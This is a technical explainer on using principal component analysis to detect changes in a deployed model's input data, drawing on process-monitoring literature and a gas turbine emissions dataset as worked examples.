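# Using principal component analysis to detect changes in a deployed model's input data

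## What the check does and the ideas it rests on

Principal component analysis (PCA) turns many correlated measurements into a smaller set of variables called principal components, each a weighted sum of the original measurements. Analysts can use it to check whether the data reaching a deployed predictive model still resemble its training data. They fit the components to reference data that represent normal conditions, usually taken from the training data, and then compute the same components for the new data. If the new values fall in a different region from the reference values, or if the components reproduce the new records poorly, the inputs have probably changed.

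The direct test is to compare the model's predictions with what actually happened, but the outcomes often arrive too late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from business: a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, and a loan default shows up months after the decision to lend. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that in health care, labels (the true outcomes) are expensive, or the model predicts events so far ahead that no label exists yet.

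Chemical plants have had the same problem for decades. Many of them run soft sensors, models that estimate a quality such as purity from temperatures, pressures and flows, because no instrument can measure that quality continuously. Plants usually take a laboratory sample once per eight-hour shift or once a day, according to the survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), and the results arrive hours or even days after sampling, according to *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022). *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes soft sensors that plants stop updating after validation and that then keep supplying biased estimates to control systems, alarms and production schedules. Siang and colleagues report that when Kano and Ogawa surveyed Japanese industry in 2010, the most pressing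 problem with soft sensors was maintenance rather than accuracy.

Inputs, however, arrive with every prediction, so people monitor those instead. They are an imperfect substitute because, as Leest and colleagues note, changes in the inputs correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance. The correlation is weak largely because data can change in different ways.

### Types of shift

A mineral thickener is a tank in which solids settle out of a slurry. Suppose a soft sensor estimates the concentration of the thick slurry at the bottom. Let x be the sensor's inputs and y the true concentration. Then p(x) is the distribution of the inputs, and p(y | x) is the distribution of the concentration given the inputs.

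A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the reference data and the new data. If the company installs the same soft sensor on a second thickener with a different typical flow, the distribution shift is present from the first minute. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time, as when deposits build up in a pipe and the pressure readings rise slowly over several months. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) also counts an abrupt switch as drift, along with incremental drift, where the distribution moves smoothly. It calls drift "gradual" when records come from both the old and the new distribution during a transition period, and "reoccurring" when old conditions return, for instance with the seasons.

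Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, the mine might start sending poorer ore, so that the thickener spends most of its time at loads that were rare in the training data. Any given set of readings still goes with the same concentration as before. The model's estimates remain good if it fits the true relation well at those loads, but they may be far off if it had too few training examples there.

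Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). For example, if the plant switches to a new reagent and the solids settle differently, readings that used to correspond to one concentration now correspond to another. The soft sensor's formula is then wrong, even if it fitted the old data well.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) lists half a dozen names for distribution shift in general, and definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other, including one under which p(y | x) changes. Its own definition of concept shift is narrower than the one here because, in problems where the inputs cause the outcome, it requires the distribution of the inputs to stay the same. Hinder and colleagues report that a change in p(x) is also called "virtual drift" or "data drift", and a change in p(y | x) is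 also called "real drift" or "concept drift". Readers of a monitoring tool's manual should check which meaning its makers intended.

The distinction matters because a check on inputs can respond only to changes in p(x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate concept shift with a single input whose values form two humps, centred at −2 and 2, both before and after the change. Only the rule that links the input to the class is different, so no method that uses inputs alone, including PCA, could detect the change. *What Changed?* (2026) makes the same point, that detectors using only inputs miss every pure concept change. In a real plant, the inputs often change too, since a new reagent may well disturb the temperatures and flows. The check can then raise an alarm during a concept shift, but it cannot identify it as one.

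Faulty instruments also make it harder to distinguish covariate shift from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Siang and colleagues mention that pressure taps can plug up through fouling or cold and give incorrect readings. If a tap on the thickener plugs and reads low, the recorded inputs move, which looks like covariate shift. But a low reading used to go with a dilute slurry and now goes with any slurry, so the relation between the *recorded* inputs and the outcome has changed, even though the thickener has not. Leest and colleagues make this argument for data pipelines, where a failed join between two tables can fill an active customer's activity counts with zeros, so that the model receives the record of an inactive customer.

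### How PCA works

The simplest approach is to monitor each input on its own chart, but this can miss a fault even with only two variables. *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995) gives an example of a product with two quality measurements whose correlation is −0.94. Every lot lies within the 99% limits on both charts, including one that a customer had complained about. The fault appears only on a plot of the two measurements together, where that lot lies well outside the narrow ellipse that the other lots form.

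With hundreds of variables, nobody can inspect every pair. MacGregor and Kourti observe that only a few underlying events drive a process at any time, and that the many measurements reflect those events. PCA exploits this redundancy. The calculation below starts from reference data consisting of n records of d variables each.

1. Centre and scale. Subtract from each variable its mean in the reference data and divide by its standard deviation there, so that every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. PCA ranks directions by variance, and variance depends on units; without scaling, a pressure in pascals would swamp the same pressure in bar.
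2. Form the correlation matrix, R = ZᵀZ / (n − 1), where Z is the table of standardised values with one row per record. The entry in row i and column j is the correlation between variables i and j.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of R, that is, the vectors v of length 1 and the numbers λ for which Rv = λv. The entries of v are the loadings, the weights of the original variables in one component, and λ is that component's variance. Sort the components from the largest λ to the smallest. The eigenvalues add up to d, so λ/d is the component's share of the total variance.
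4. Compute the scores. For a standardised record z, the score on a component is t = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_d z_d. In the reference data, scores on different components are uncorrelated.
5. Keep the k components with the largest variances and set the others aside.
6. Reconstruct the record by multiplying each retained component's loadings by the record's score and adding up the results. The difference between the record and its reconstruction is the part that the k components do not capture.

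The analyst computes a new record's scores in the same way, using the means, standard deviations and loadings of the reference data. The analyst does not refit these values, because a new fit would adapt to the change that the check is supposed to find. The sign of each component's loadings is arbitrary, so two programs may return scores with opposite signs for the same component.

*The process chemometrics approach to process monitoring and fault detection* (Wise and Gallagher, 1996) illustrates the idea with a cloud of points in three dimensions that lies close to a flat sheet. Two components span the sheet. A point's scores give its position on the sheet, and its reconstruction error is its distance from the sheet. Two standard statistics track these quantities, T² for unusual positions on the sheet and Q for distance from it.

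The amount of compression to expect depends on the data. Wise and Gallagher analysed temperatures from 16 places in the molten glass of a test plant for turning nuclear waste into glass. They centred the data without scaling them. The first component held 88.1% of the variance, the second 6.7% and the third 2.0%, so three components together held 96.8%. The components also made physical sense. Thermocouples near the surface had the largest loadings on the first component, and its scores rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern that followed the level of the glass.

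### A two-variable example

The smallest case that shows everything has two variables. Imagine two thermometers in the same vessel, with standardised readings z₁ and z₂ and a correlation of 0.9 in the reference data. The correlation matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 in the other two places. Its eigenvalues solve

(1 − λ)² − 0.9² = 0,

which gives 1 − λ = ±0.9, and so λ = 1.9 or λ = 0.1. The matching scores are

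t₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and t₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The first component is the sum of the readings divided by √2, and it measures how hot the vessel is. The second is their difference divided by √2, and it measures how far the thermometers disagree. Dividing by √2 keeps each set of weights at length 1. The plain sum has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, and the plain difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Dividing by √2 halves these variances to 1.9 and 0.1. Since the total is 2, the first component carries 1.9/2, or 95%, of the variance. For any positive correlation r, the two variances are 1 + r and 1 − r.

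If the check keeps only the first component, a record with readings 1.2 and 0.8 has t₁ = 2.0/√2 ≈ 1.41, and its reconstruction is 1.0 and 1.0. The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, close to the reference average of 0.1. A record with readings 1 and −1 has t₁ = 0 and a reconstruction of 0 and 0, so its squared error is 2, twenty times the average, even though each reading is only one standard deviation from its thermometer's mean.

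Jackson (1991), in *A User's Guide To Principal Components*, works through a similar case with made-up measurements of a chemical's concentration in 15 samples, each tested by two laboratory methods. The two methods' results correlate at about 0.89. Jackson leaves the data unscaled, so the first component's weights are slightly unequal, at 0.72 and 0.69. The two components have variances of 1.4465 and 0.0864, so the first again holds about 94% of the total.

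### Where the practice comes from

Karl Pearson introduced PCA in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed its modern form in 1933. Its use to detect problems in industrial production began at Eastman Kodak, where Jackson was a statistician and Bob Morris a chemist. In 1957 the two published *An Application of Multivariate Quality Control to Photographic Processing*. With the computers of the time, analyzing more than a modest number of variables was laborious.

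Jackson and Mudholkar (1979), in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated With Principal Component Analysis*, added tests for the residual, the part of a record that the retained components leave out. One procedure tests a single record and another tests a group. These tests mattered because a new type of event can change a record's residual without changing its scores on the retained components, in which case a chart of the scores would not show the change.

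By the 1990s plant computers were logging hundreds of variables every few seconds, and chemical engineers took up both ideas. MacGregor and Kourti credit a cluster of papers from 1991 with setting out the method for continuous processes, and their own review and that of Wise and Gallagher a year later summarised the field. One of MacGregor and Kourti's demonstrations comes close to the situation of a deployed model whose outcomes arrive late. In a simulated polyethylene reactor, quality measurements came once an hour and process readings much more often. When fouling began in one section, charts of the scores and of the reconstruction error both gave an alarm before the laboratory data were available. (The components there came from partial least squares, a relative of PCA that also uses the quality data when it chooses its weights.)

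The approach is still used: *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) includes a PCA monitor in a simulated acetone plant where language-model agents diagnose faults and propose actions for an operator.

### Watching a process and watching a model's inputs

The mathematics carries over from plants to models unchanged. The purpose does not, and some habits of process monitoring need adjusting as a result.

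A process engineer looks for what MacGregor and Kourti call special events, to find and remove their causes. A cause such as a fouled reactor is itself the problem to fix. Someone responsible for a model needs to catch wrong predictions, and a change in the inputs is only a hint of them. In the glass plant, one thermocouple developed a bias. The glass was fine, but the thermocouple's readings no longer moved with those of its neighbours, so the reconstruction error jumped. An operator would only need to replace the thermocouple. A model that uses that temperature may give bad predictions as soon as the bias appears, or its predictions may hardly change, depending on how heavily it relies on that input.

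PCA loadings reflect how the inputs vary together, not how much the model relies on each one. The predictions may depend most on a variable that contributes little to the leading components. Leest and colleagues give a similar example for data pipelines, where a fault that wipes out a whole group of columns might do little damage, while a short delay in refreshing another column does a great deal. The size of a shift on a PCA chart is therefore a poor guide to the size of the harm. Some alarms also occur when there is no harm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* criticises existing methods for false positives when a shift leaves performance intact.

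The two uses also need different reference data. For monitoring a process, MacGregor and Kourti advise using only periods of good operation. For a model that infers quality across a range of conditions, they want training data that cover the whole range, evenly if possible. A PCA fitted to this broader data won't flag some conditions that a plant monitor would. That is usually right for the model, which was trained on those conditions, but it makes the chart poor at detecting plant faults.

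Control systems can also change the correlations without any change in the equipment. Siang and colleagues retell MacGregor's example of a distillation column. Raising the reflux, the liquid that returns to the top of the column, makes the product purer. But under automatic control the data show a negative correlation, because the controller raises the reflux whenever purity falls. Process engineers consider a switch to manual control a change of operating mode. After the switch, a soft sensor that estimates purity from reflux may have the sign of the relation wrong if it was trained only on data from automatic control. A PCA of the sensor's inputs will still look normal if the reflux stays within its usual range and keeps its usual correlations with the other inputs.

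## Choosing the reference data and fitting the components

The reference data determine the check's means, scales, loadings and control limits, so the check treats whatever is in those data as normal. It may therefore miss a fault that also occurred in the reference data, and it may raise an alarm over a harmless condition that they lack.

### Which period to use

Makers of monitoring software disagree about whether to use the model's training data as the reference. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* recommends it as the baseline for detecting changes in the inputs. This makes sense because a model may fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Evidently AI's *How to choose a reference dataset in ML monitoring* recommends validation data or earlier batches of live data instead, and training data only if nothing else is available.

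One of Evidently AI's reasons is that people process training data before using it. For example, a bank training a fraud model might raise the share of frauds in its training set from one in a thousand to one in two. Live payments would then differ from the training set from the first day, and the alarm would stay on permanently.

Training data can also make the limits too tight. NannyML's *There's Data Drift, But Does It Matter?*, a blog post from another maker of monitoring software, describes an experiment in which using training data as the reference produced more alarms than using test data. The effect is probably largest for methods that use the model's predictions, which are unusually accurate on its training data. PCA is affected less, because components reconstruct the records they were fitted to only slightly better than other records from the same period.

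Splitting the reference data avoids this. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) estimates the means and components from one part and sets the control limits for T² and Q from the other. If the records form a time series, the two parts should be separate stretches of time, because a random split gives nearly every record a close neighbour in the other part. Vyas and Mercangöz used the same 3,040 samples, about 25 hours of simulated normal operation, to estimate the means and components and to set the limits. For each statistic, they used the larger of a theoretical 99% limit and the 99th percentile in those samples, which favours fewer alarms.

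The main alternative to training data is data from a recent period when the model worked well. These records have passed through the same pipeline as the new data, and Microsoft's ready-made setup uses recent live data by default, although the company recommends training data. The period should count as good only if its outcomes have since arrived and the predictions proved accurate. This reference shows only what has changed since that period. If the inputs had already moved away from the training data by then, the chart will show nothing unusual even though the model is receiving inputs outside the range it was trained on. A short period also misses seasonal variation, so if the reference comes from June, normal December data may look like a fault.

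The analyst can use both, comparing the first live data with the training set once to find any mismatch, and then monitoring against held-out data or a good period.

The reference can stay fixed or slide behind the new data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in online retail, uses both variants. A sliding reference can catch abrupt changes but can miss slow ones because it moves with them. Suppose a reading rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day. Each week then differs from the week before by only 0.07 standard deviations, but after a year the reading is 3.65 standard deviations from a fixed reference. To detect slow drift, the reference should therefore stay fixed until someone deliberately replaces it. If the reference slides, Microsoft advises keeping it from overlapping with the new data, for example by comparing the last seven days with the 24 days before them.

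### Cleaning the reference data

MacGregor and Kourti leave out any period with an event that they would like to detect later, but Evidently AI recommends including realistic problems such as sensor outages in the reference. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the analyst decides, for each kind of record, whether it should raise an alarm. If the model still performs well during brief outages and nobody would act on one, they belong in the reference.

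Outliers should be examined before they are deleted. When MacGregor and Kourti analyse historical data, they discard measurement errors but investigate lone points and small clusters, and they want more data from any cluster that reflects a real event. Among 1,000 readings with a standard deviation of 1, a single false value left in, 100 units from the mean, raises the standard deviation to about 3.3, so later shifts in that variable look less than a third of their true size.

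A common way to remove outliers is to delete everything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Siang and colleagues warn that this may fail when a process has several operating modes, because the mean and standard deviation differ between modes. They suggest a moving time window or a model-based method instead. They also warn against removing shutdowns by deleting every record with a feed rate below some threshold. This deletes low readings outside the shutdown too, and those may be signs of a process upset or a faulty instrument. It is safer to find the start and end of each shutdown and delete the records between them.

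The reference data should include transitions between operating points if the model makes predictions during them. Siang and colleagues describe a simple way to find transitions using the ratio of two variance estimates, which stays near 1 while the process is steady.

PCA in its basic form also needs complete records. NannyML's *Data Reconstruction with PCA*, the manual for a tool that monitors reconstruction error, describes a default that fills gaps in numerical inputs with the mean and gaps in categorical inputs with the most frequent value. This can create false alarms. In the earlier example of two thermometers with a correlation of 0.9, if the first reads 2 and the second is missing, the default would enter the mean, 0, for the second. The squared reconstruction error is then 2, twenty times the reference average, although the vessel is merely hot. Filling gaps in the reference data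 also weakens the correlations that PCA relies on. Deleting incomplete records avoids both problems, but it discards usable data and can bias the sample if gaps are more common under some conditions. With either method, the share of missing values should be charted separately.

An input that is constant in the reference data has a standard deviation of zero, so the analyst cannot standardise it and has to exclude it from the PCA. A simple rule can detect any change in it. Siang and colleagues add that a constant signal may itself indicate a fault in the instrument or the data store.

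### Scaling

Suppose a temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C, a pressure has a standard deviation of 2 kilopascals, and their correlation is 0.6. Without scaling, both variances are 4 and the covariance is 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 2.4, so the first component gives the two variables equal weight. A kilopascal is ten millibars, so if the plant records the same pressure in millibars, the variance of the pressure becomes 400, the covariance becomes 24, and the first component is almost entirely pressure.

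| Data | Weight of temperature | Weight of pressure | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled, pressure in kilopascals | 0.71 | 0.71 | 80% |
| Unscaled, pressure in millibars | 0.06 | 1.00 | 99.4% |
| Standardised, either unit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 80% |

Nothing in the vessel has changed. Standardising removes the dependence on units, because the correlation is 0.6 in either case.

If all variables share a unit, as the temperatures in the glass plant did, it may be worth keeping the differences in their variances by not standardizing them. For quality control, MacGregor and Kourti often prefer to scale each variable by its specification limits or some other measure of importance. Someone monitoring a model could give more weight to the inputs that most affect its predictions, or follow Microsoft's suggestion to monitor only the most important ones.

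Standardising also exaggerates small changes in nearly constant inputs, because it gives them the same variance as inputs that vary widely. If a valve position had a standard deviation of only 0.1% in the reference data, a harmless move of 1% counts as ten standard deviations.

### Why the fitted values stay fixed

Refitting the means, standard deviations or loadings to the new data would hide part of the change. Suppose both thermometers start reading two reference standard deviations higher. The average score on the first component moves from 0 to (2 + 2)/√2 ≈ 2.83 if the scores are computed with the reference means, but stays at 0 if they are computed with means taken from the new data.

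Fitting one PCA to old and new data pooled together can also keep a change from being flagged. With equal amounts of each, the pooled mean lies halfway between the two groups, so limits computed from the pooled data will not mark the new group as abnormal, though a plot may still show two clusters.

Fitting a PCA to pooled reference and new data can completely hide a change in correlation. In NannyML's artificial "butterfly" dataset, two inputs switch from a positive to a negative correlation while each keeps the same distribution. Charts of the individual inputs don't reveal this change, but a PCA fitted to the reference data alone shows a clear change in reconstruction error.

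Fitting the components to pooled old and new data can hide a change in the correlation between the thermometers. Suppose the correlation changes from 0.9 to −0.9 and the check keeps one component. With the reference loadings, the average squared error rises from 0.1 to 1.9. In a pool with equal amounts of old and new data, the two correlations cancel, both eigenvalues are about 1, and the direction of the first component depends on chance. If it lies along z₁, the average squared error is 1 for both old and new records, so the statistic shows no change.

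Pooled results also depend on how much new data the analyst includes, and each new fit changes last month's scores. Pooling is still useful for exploring past records. MacGregor and Kourti begin a historical analysis with all the data because nobody knows yet which periods were normal.

### How many components to keep

The simplest rule is to keep enough components to explain a chosen share of the variance. Common choices are between 70% and 90%, but some fall outside that range. NannyML's default is 65%, while Vyas and Mercangöz kept 23 components for 42 variables, which explained 95.6%.

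Another method is the scree plot, a graph of the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The analyst looks for an elbow where the steep part ends and keeps the components before it. Many plots have no clear elbow, so two people may keep different numbers of components.

MacGregor and Kourti consider cross-validation perhaps the most reliable method for choosing the number of components. The analyst hides part of the data, fits the components to the rest, predicts the hidden values, and stops adding components when the predictions stop improving. The hidden part should be single values within a record. If the analyst hides whole records and then reconstructs them from their own scores, the error can only fall as components are added, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

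These rules are meant to describe the data compactly, which is not quite what detection needs. A check that uses both T² and Q covers the whole record, so the number of components only determines which part each statistic covers. If the analyst keeps too few components, ordinary variation ends up in Q and raises its limit, so Q can miss small faults. Keeping too many adds components with tiny variances to T². MacGregor and Kourti point out that T² divides each squared score by its variance, so slight deviations in these components can cause an alarm. For a component with a variance of 0.0001, a score of 0.05 adds 25 to T². If the analyst keeps every component, Q is always zero.

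The choice matters even more when someone looks only at plots of the leading scores. In the thermometer example, a 90% rule keeps the first component and drops the second, the only one that shows the instruments disagreeing.

An analyst with records of past faults can try different numbers of components, checking how well each detects those faults and how many false alarms it raises on held-out normal data. Sometimes no number of components works. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) reports that ordinary PCA charts detected an easy fault but largely missed a difficult one, and that adding components did not help. It concludes that a linear method was unsuitable for that fault.

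### Several normal states

Many systems have more than one normal condition, such as day and night or different products. MacGregor and Kourti describe 350 hours of data from a mineral flotation plant that fell into three clusters, each with its own operating conditions. If a single PCA is fitted to such data, its leading components mostly describe the differences between clusters, and its limits must be wide enough to include them all. A record halfway between two clusters may then look normal even if the plant has never run that way.

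The alternative is a separate reference for each state. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) uses separate components and thresholds for each operating mode. Bette, Schreckenberg and Guhr (2023), in *Sensitivity of Principal Components to System Changes in the Presence of Non-Stationarity*, measured how much it helps to know the states. They give the example of a lamp that normally shines either red or blue. An observer who does not know this compares the lamp's colour with the average, violet, and can recognise a new colour only if it differs from violet by more than red and blue do.

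In the simulations, the variables are normally distributed, and each state is defined by its means, standard deviations and correlations. The following steps simulate changes in correlation for D variables and S states.

1. Draw a correlation matrix for each state, either independently or by altering one random matrix, and average the matrices entry by entry.
2. Choose one state at random, choose between 2 and D variables, and multiply the correlations among them by a random factor between 0 and 1.
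3. To measure detection with knowledge of the states, project the changed data onto each component of the correct state. Record the distance from that state's normal distribution.
4. To measure detection without this knowledge, use the components of the average state and record the distance from the average. Subtract the largest distance between any normal state and the average, and count negative results as zero.
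5. Repeat this for 1,000 changes in each of 1,000 sets of states.

The measure is the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂,

H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

A shift of two standard deviations with no change in spread gives H ≈ 0.63.

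Of two further sets of simulations, one shifted the means by up to 3 in either direction, and the other multiplied the standard deviations by a factor between 1/3 and 3. In each set, the normal states also differed from one another in the property that the change affected.

Knowing the states improved detection for all three types of change. The gain was usually largest for the minor components, which were also the most sensitive in a single-state system. When the correlations changed and the three normal states were variants of one another, the minor components still gave some signal without knowledge of the states. With seven states, the signal disappeared. If the states were unrelated, their correlations largely cancelled out when averaged, leaving components with little meaning.

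Part of this result follows from the method. Along any fixed direction, the distance from the average minus the largest normal distance cannot exceed the distance from the correct state, because Hellinger distances obey the triangle inequality. The simulations are therefore more useful for estimating the size of the gain than for showing that there is one. They also assume that the analyst always knows the correct state, so the gain in practice is likely to be smaller.

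Bette and colleagues also advise computing reference correlations over periods, or epochs, about as long as the new data cover. Correlations over a long span may be mostly positive because everything follows a common trend, while those over shorter spans show more structure. If the new data cover one hour, the reference should consist of one-hour epochs.

They tried the method on traffic counts recorded every minute in 2015 by 35 detectors on the Cologne orbital motorway. They defined normal days as Mondays to Thursdays, excluding bank holidays. They left out Fridays because the afternoon rush hour is more spread out. They also dropped every minute with a missing value so that the correlation matrix would be valid. They then computed a correlation matrix for each hour and grouped them into two clusters.

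In one cluster, traffic at all the detectors was strongly correlated. This pattern was typical from 5 to 7 am and at 8 pm, when traffic rises or falls everywhere at once. In the other cluster, only neighbouring detectors showed much correlation. Splitting the day wherever the dominant cluster changed, and once more at midnight, gave five periods: midnight to 4 am, 5 to 7 am, 8 am to 7 pm, 8 pm, and 9 to 11 pm.

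The threshold for each period was the largest Hellinger distance on one random workday. The test days were a random Sunday and the start of the summer bank holidays. Both stood out more clearly with the five periods than with a single reference for the whole day, especially when the average distance, rather than the distance in a single hour, had to exceed the threshold. No component's average distance exceeded the threshold on either day without the periods, but some did in at least one period when the periods were used.

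This is a small test, with one workday for setting the thresholds and two days for detection. It also did not confirm that minor components are the most sensitive, which Bette and colleagues say holds only on average over many systems.

To use separate references, the analyst needs a rule that assigns each new record to a state. A clock or a product code works well because it does not depend on the inputs under test. Assigning each record to the state it resembles most is riskier, since a faulty sensor can make a daytime record look like a night-time one. Splitting the reference data also leaves fewer records for each state, which makes its components less reliable. Separate references cannot show a change in how often each state occurs. If a plant doubles its night shifts, every record may look normal for its state even though the distribution of the model's inputs has shifted. Counting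 the records in each state will reveal the shift.

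## Plotting the scores and reading the plot

Once the components are fixed, every record has a score on each of them, and the analyst can plot the scores of the reference data and the new data on the same axes. This score plot is a good place to start because it can show several kinds of change at once.

### Drawing the plot

1. Compute the scores of all records with the reference means, standard deviations and loadings.
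2. Plot the first score horizontally and the second vertically, with the same scale on both axes. Draw the reference data in grey and the new data over them, in a different colour for each period, such as a month or a year.
3. Add an ellipse that encloses most of the reference data.
4. Plot each retained score against time, since the score plot does not show the order of the records.

The ellipse is the curve

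t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ = c,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances of the two scores in the reference data. If the scores are normally distributed and the reference set is large, c = 5.99 encloses 95% of records and c = 9.21 encloses 99%. A small reference set needs a larger ellipse, because the estimated means and variances are less certain. For 25 records, a formula in MacGregor and Kourti gives c ≈ 7.4 for 95%.

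Even if nothing changes, about 5% of records fall outside the 95% ellipse, or about 438 in a year of hourly data, so a few points outside mean little. It is more useful to check whether the share outside has grown and whether those points lie on one side. If the reference data form several clusters, the grey points are a better guide than the ellipse.

With thousands of records, the points drawn last hide the others. A separate panel for each period, with identical axes, solves this.

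Plotting only the first two scores may not reveal all unusual data. MacGregor and Kourti analysed 25 batches from an industrial polymer reactor, two of which the producer had classed as bad. One bad batch stood out on the first component, but the other stood out only on the fourth, so a plot of the first two would not have revealed it.

### What the patterns can mean

If the whole cloud has moved, the averages of some variables have changed. The plant may be running at a higher load, or an instrument may have developed a constant error. The cloud's centre also moves if the same operating states occur in different proportions.

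A wider cloud means the new data vary more, perhaps because the plant now runs under more varied conditions or because an instrument has become noisy. A narrower cloud often means only that the new data cover less time, since the weather varies less in one week in June than over a year. It can also mean that an instrument is stuck at one value.

A separate cluster suggests a distinct operating state, or a sudden fault that affects many records similarly. In the flotation plant described earlier, MacGregor and Kourti linked one cluster to low copper in the feed, low lead recovery and an unusual dosage of two reagents. (The scores came from partial least squares, but the analyst reads such a plot the same way.) They recommend concentrating on the transitions between clusters. Single points far from the rest may be unusual operating conditions or measurement errors, according to *Principal Component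 Analysis (PCA)*, a guide to the Python package process_improve.

The cloud can also tilt. In the reference data the scores are uncorrelated, so a slope in the new data means the variables no longer vary together as they did. For the two thermometers in the earlier example, the covariance of the scores is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, so the cloud tilts if one thermometer's readings start to vary more than the other's. A change in their correlation alone does not tilt it. If the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the variances of the scores go from 1.9 and 0.1 to 1.5 and 0.5, and the cloud becomes shorter and fatter.

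If the points move gradually in one direction, the cause may be wear, fouling or a slow instrument error. A seasonal path returns to its starting point after a year, so the analyst needs more than a year of data to distinguish it from a one-way drift. Some smooth curves also appear when the process hasn't changed.

### The gas turbine data

A public data set from a power station in north-western Turkey shows how hard these patterns can be to interpret. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Turbine CO and NOx Emission Data Set* (2019) contains 36,733 hourly records from one gas turbine, covering 2011 to 2015. *Predicting CO and NOx emissions from gas turbines* (Kaya, Tüfekci and Uzun, 2019) introduced the data for building models that estimate emissions from other measurements. Operators can use such models to check the emission sensors and to estimate emissions when the sensors fail.

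Three of the nine inputs describe the weather, and the other six describe the turbine, including the energy it produces. The two outcomes are carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and acid rain. NOx averages 65 mg/m³ and ranges from 26 to 120.

Rezazadeh (2021), in *Environmental Pollution Prediction of NOx by Predictive Modelling and Process Analysis*, plotted the first two principal components of these data year by year. The text gives no loadings, but it does give the correlations between the nine inputs, which are enough to calculate them:

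| Input | Loading on component 1 | Loading on component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor discharge pressure | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Energy yield | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| Turbine exhaust pressure | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Turbine inlet temperature | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Pressure drop across the air filter | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Turbine exhaust temperature | −0.32 | 0.30 |
| Air humidity | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Air pressure | 0.04 | −0.45 |
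| Air temperature | 0.02 | 0.68 |

The variances are 4.89 and 1.80 out of a total of 9, so the two components hold 54% and 20% of the variance.

Loadings describe a movement on the plot in terms of the original variables. The typical change in an input is its loading multiplied by the distance moved along the component. One standard deviation along the first component is √4.89 ≈ 2.2. A move of that size to the right typically means that discharge pressure and energy yield are each about one standard deviation higher and exhaust temperature is 0.7 lower, while air temperature has hardly changed. This means the turbine is working harder, so the first component is mostly load. A move upwards typically means warmer, drier air and lower air pressure, so the second component is mostly weather.

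The loadings describe the usual combination of changes, but a particular movement may have a different cause. A discharge pressure reading that is wrong by 4.9 standard deviations would also move a record 2.2 units to the right, even if every other input were unchanged. The analyst should therefore check the original variables after reading the loadings.

### What the yearly plots show

Rezazadeh drew one component plot for each year and coloured the records with high NOx red. Given the correlations between NOx and the inputs, NOx has a correlation of about −0.16 with the first score and −0.45 with the second. The red points should therefore gather towards the bottom of the plot, where the records with cold air lie. This agrees with Rezazadeh's plots of the original variables, in which high NOx occurs with low air temperature and low energy yield.

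Colouring the points by outcome can reveal a change in the relation between the inputs and NOx, which the inputs alone cannot show. If the red points moved to a different part of an otherwise unchanged cloud, that relation would have changed.

Rezazadeh concludes that the component plots "indicate change in the process over years", but doesn't say whether the centre, width or shape of the cloud changed. A plot of compressor discharge pressure against turbine exhaust pressure, with a straight line fitted for each year, provides more specific evidence. The table gives the discharge pressure on each line at the average exhaust pressure of 25.6 millibars and at a high value of 35 millibars. R² is the share of the variation in discharge pressure that the line explains.

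| Year | Discharge pressure at 25.6 mbar | Discharge pressure at 35 mbar | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 12.18 bar | 14.67 bar | 0.989 |
| 2012 | 12.10 bar | 14.55 bar | 0.989 |
| 2013 | 12.09 bar | 14.53 bar | 0.992 |
| 2014 | 11.98 bar | 14.38 bar | 0.981 |
| 2015 | 11.95 bar | 14.20 bar | 0.880 |

At the same exhaust pressure, discharge pressure falls every year, and the drop is larger at high load. Rezazadeh argues that the hardware and the laws of thermodynamics determine this relation, so a change in it means that the turbine itself behaves differently. On this view, a fixed model may lose accuracy and should be replaced with models trained on recent data. Rezazadeh also suggests using component plots to detect wear early, so that maintenance can prevent failures.

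### Other explanations

The component plots are weak evidence of wear. If they use all nine inputs, as seems likely, they mostly show load and weather. Even if the turbine were in perfect condition, a year of low electricity demand would move the points left, and a warm year would move them up.

Missing hours could have a similar effect. About 16% of the 43,824 hours in the five years are absent from the data, which cover only operation between 75% and 100% of full load. If more winter hours were missing in one year than in another, the plots would differ because of the weather alone. The records are in time order but have no dates, so nobody can match the seasons exactly.

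The change in the pressure relation would also barely show in the component plots. If discharge pressure alone fell by one standard deviation, the first score would move by only 0.45, a fifth of its standard deviation, and the second would hardly move. Any differences between years in the component plots probably have little to do with the pressure lines.

The lines are better evidence because they compare years at the same exhaust pressure, which largely removes the effect of load. They still do not show that wear is the cause. Deposits in the boiler that recovers heat from the exhaust could raise the exhaust pressure without any change inside the turbine. A slowly growing error in either pressure instrument would also move the line, and replacement parts fitted during maintenance might too.

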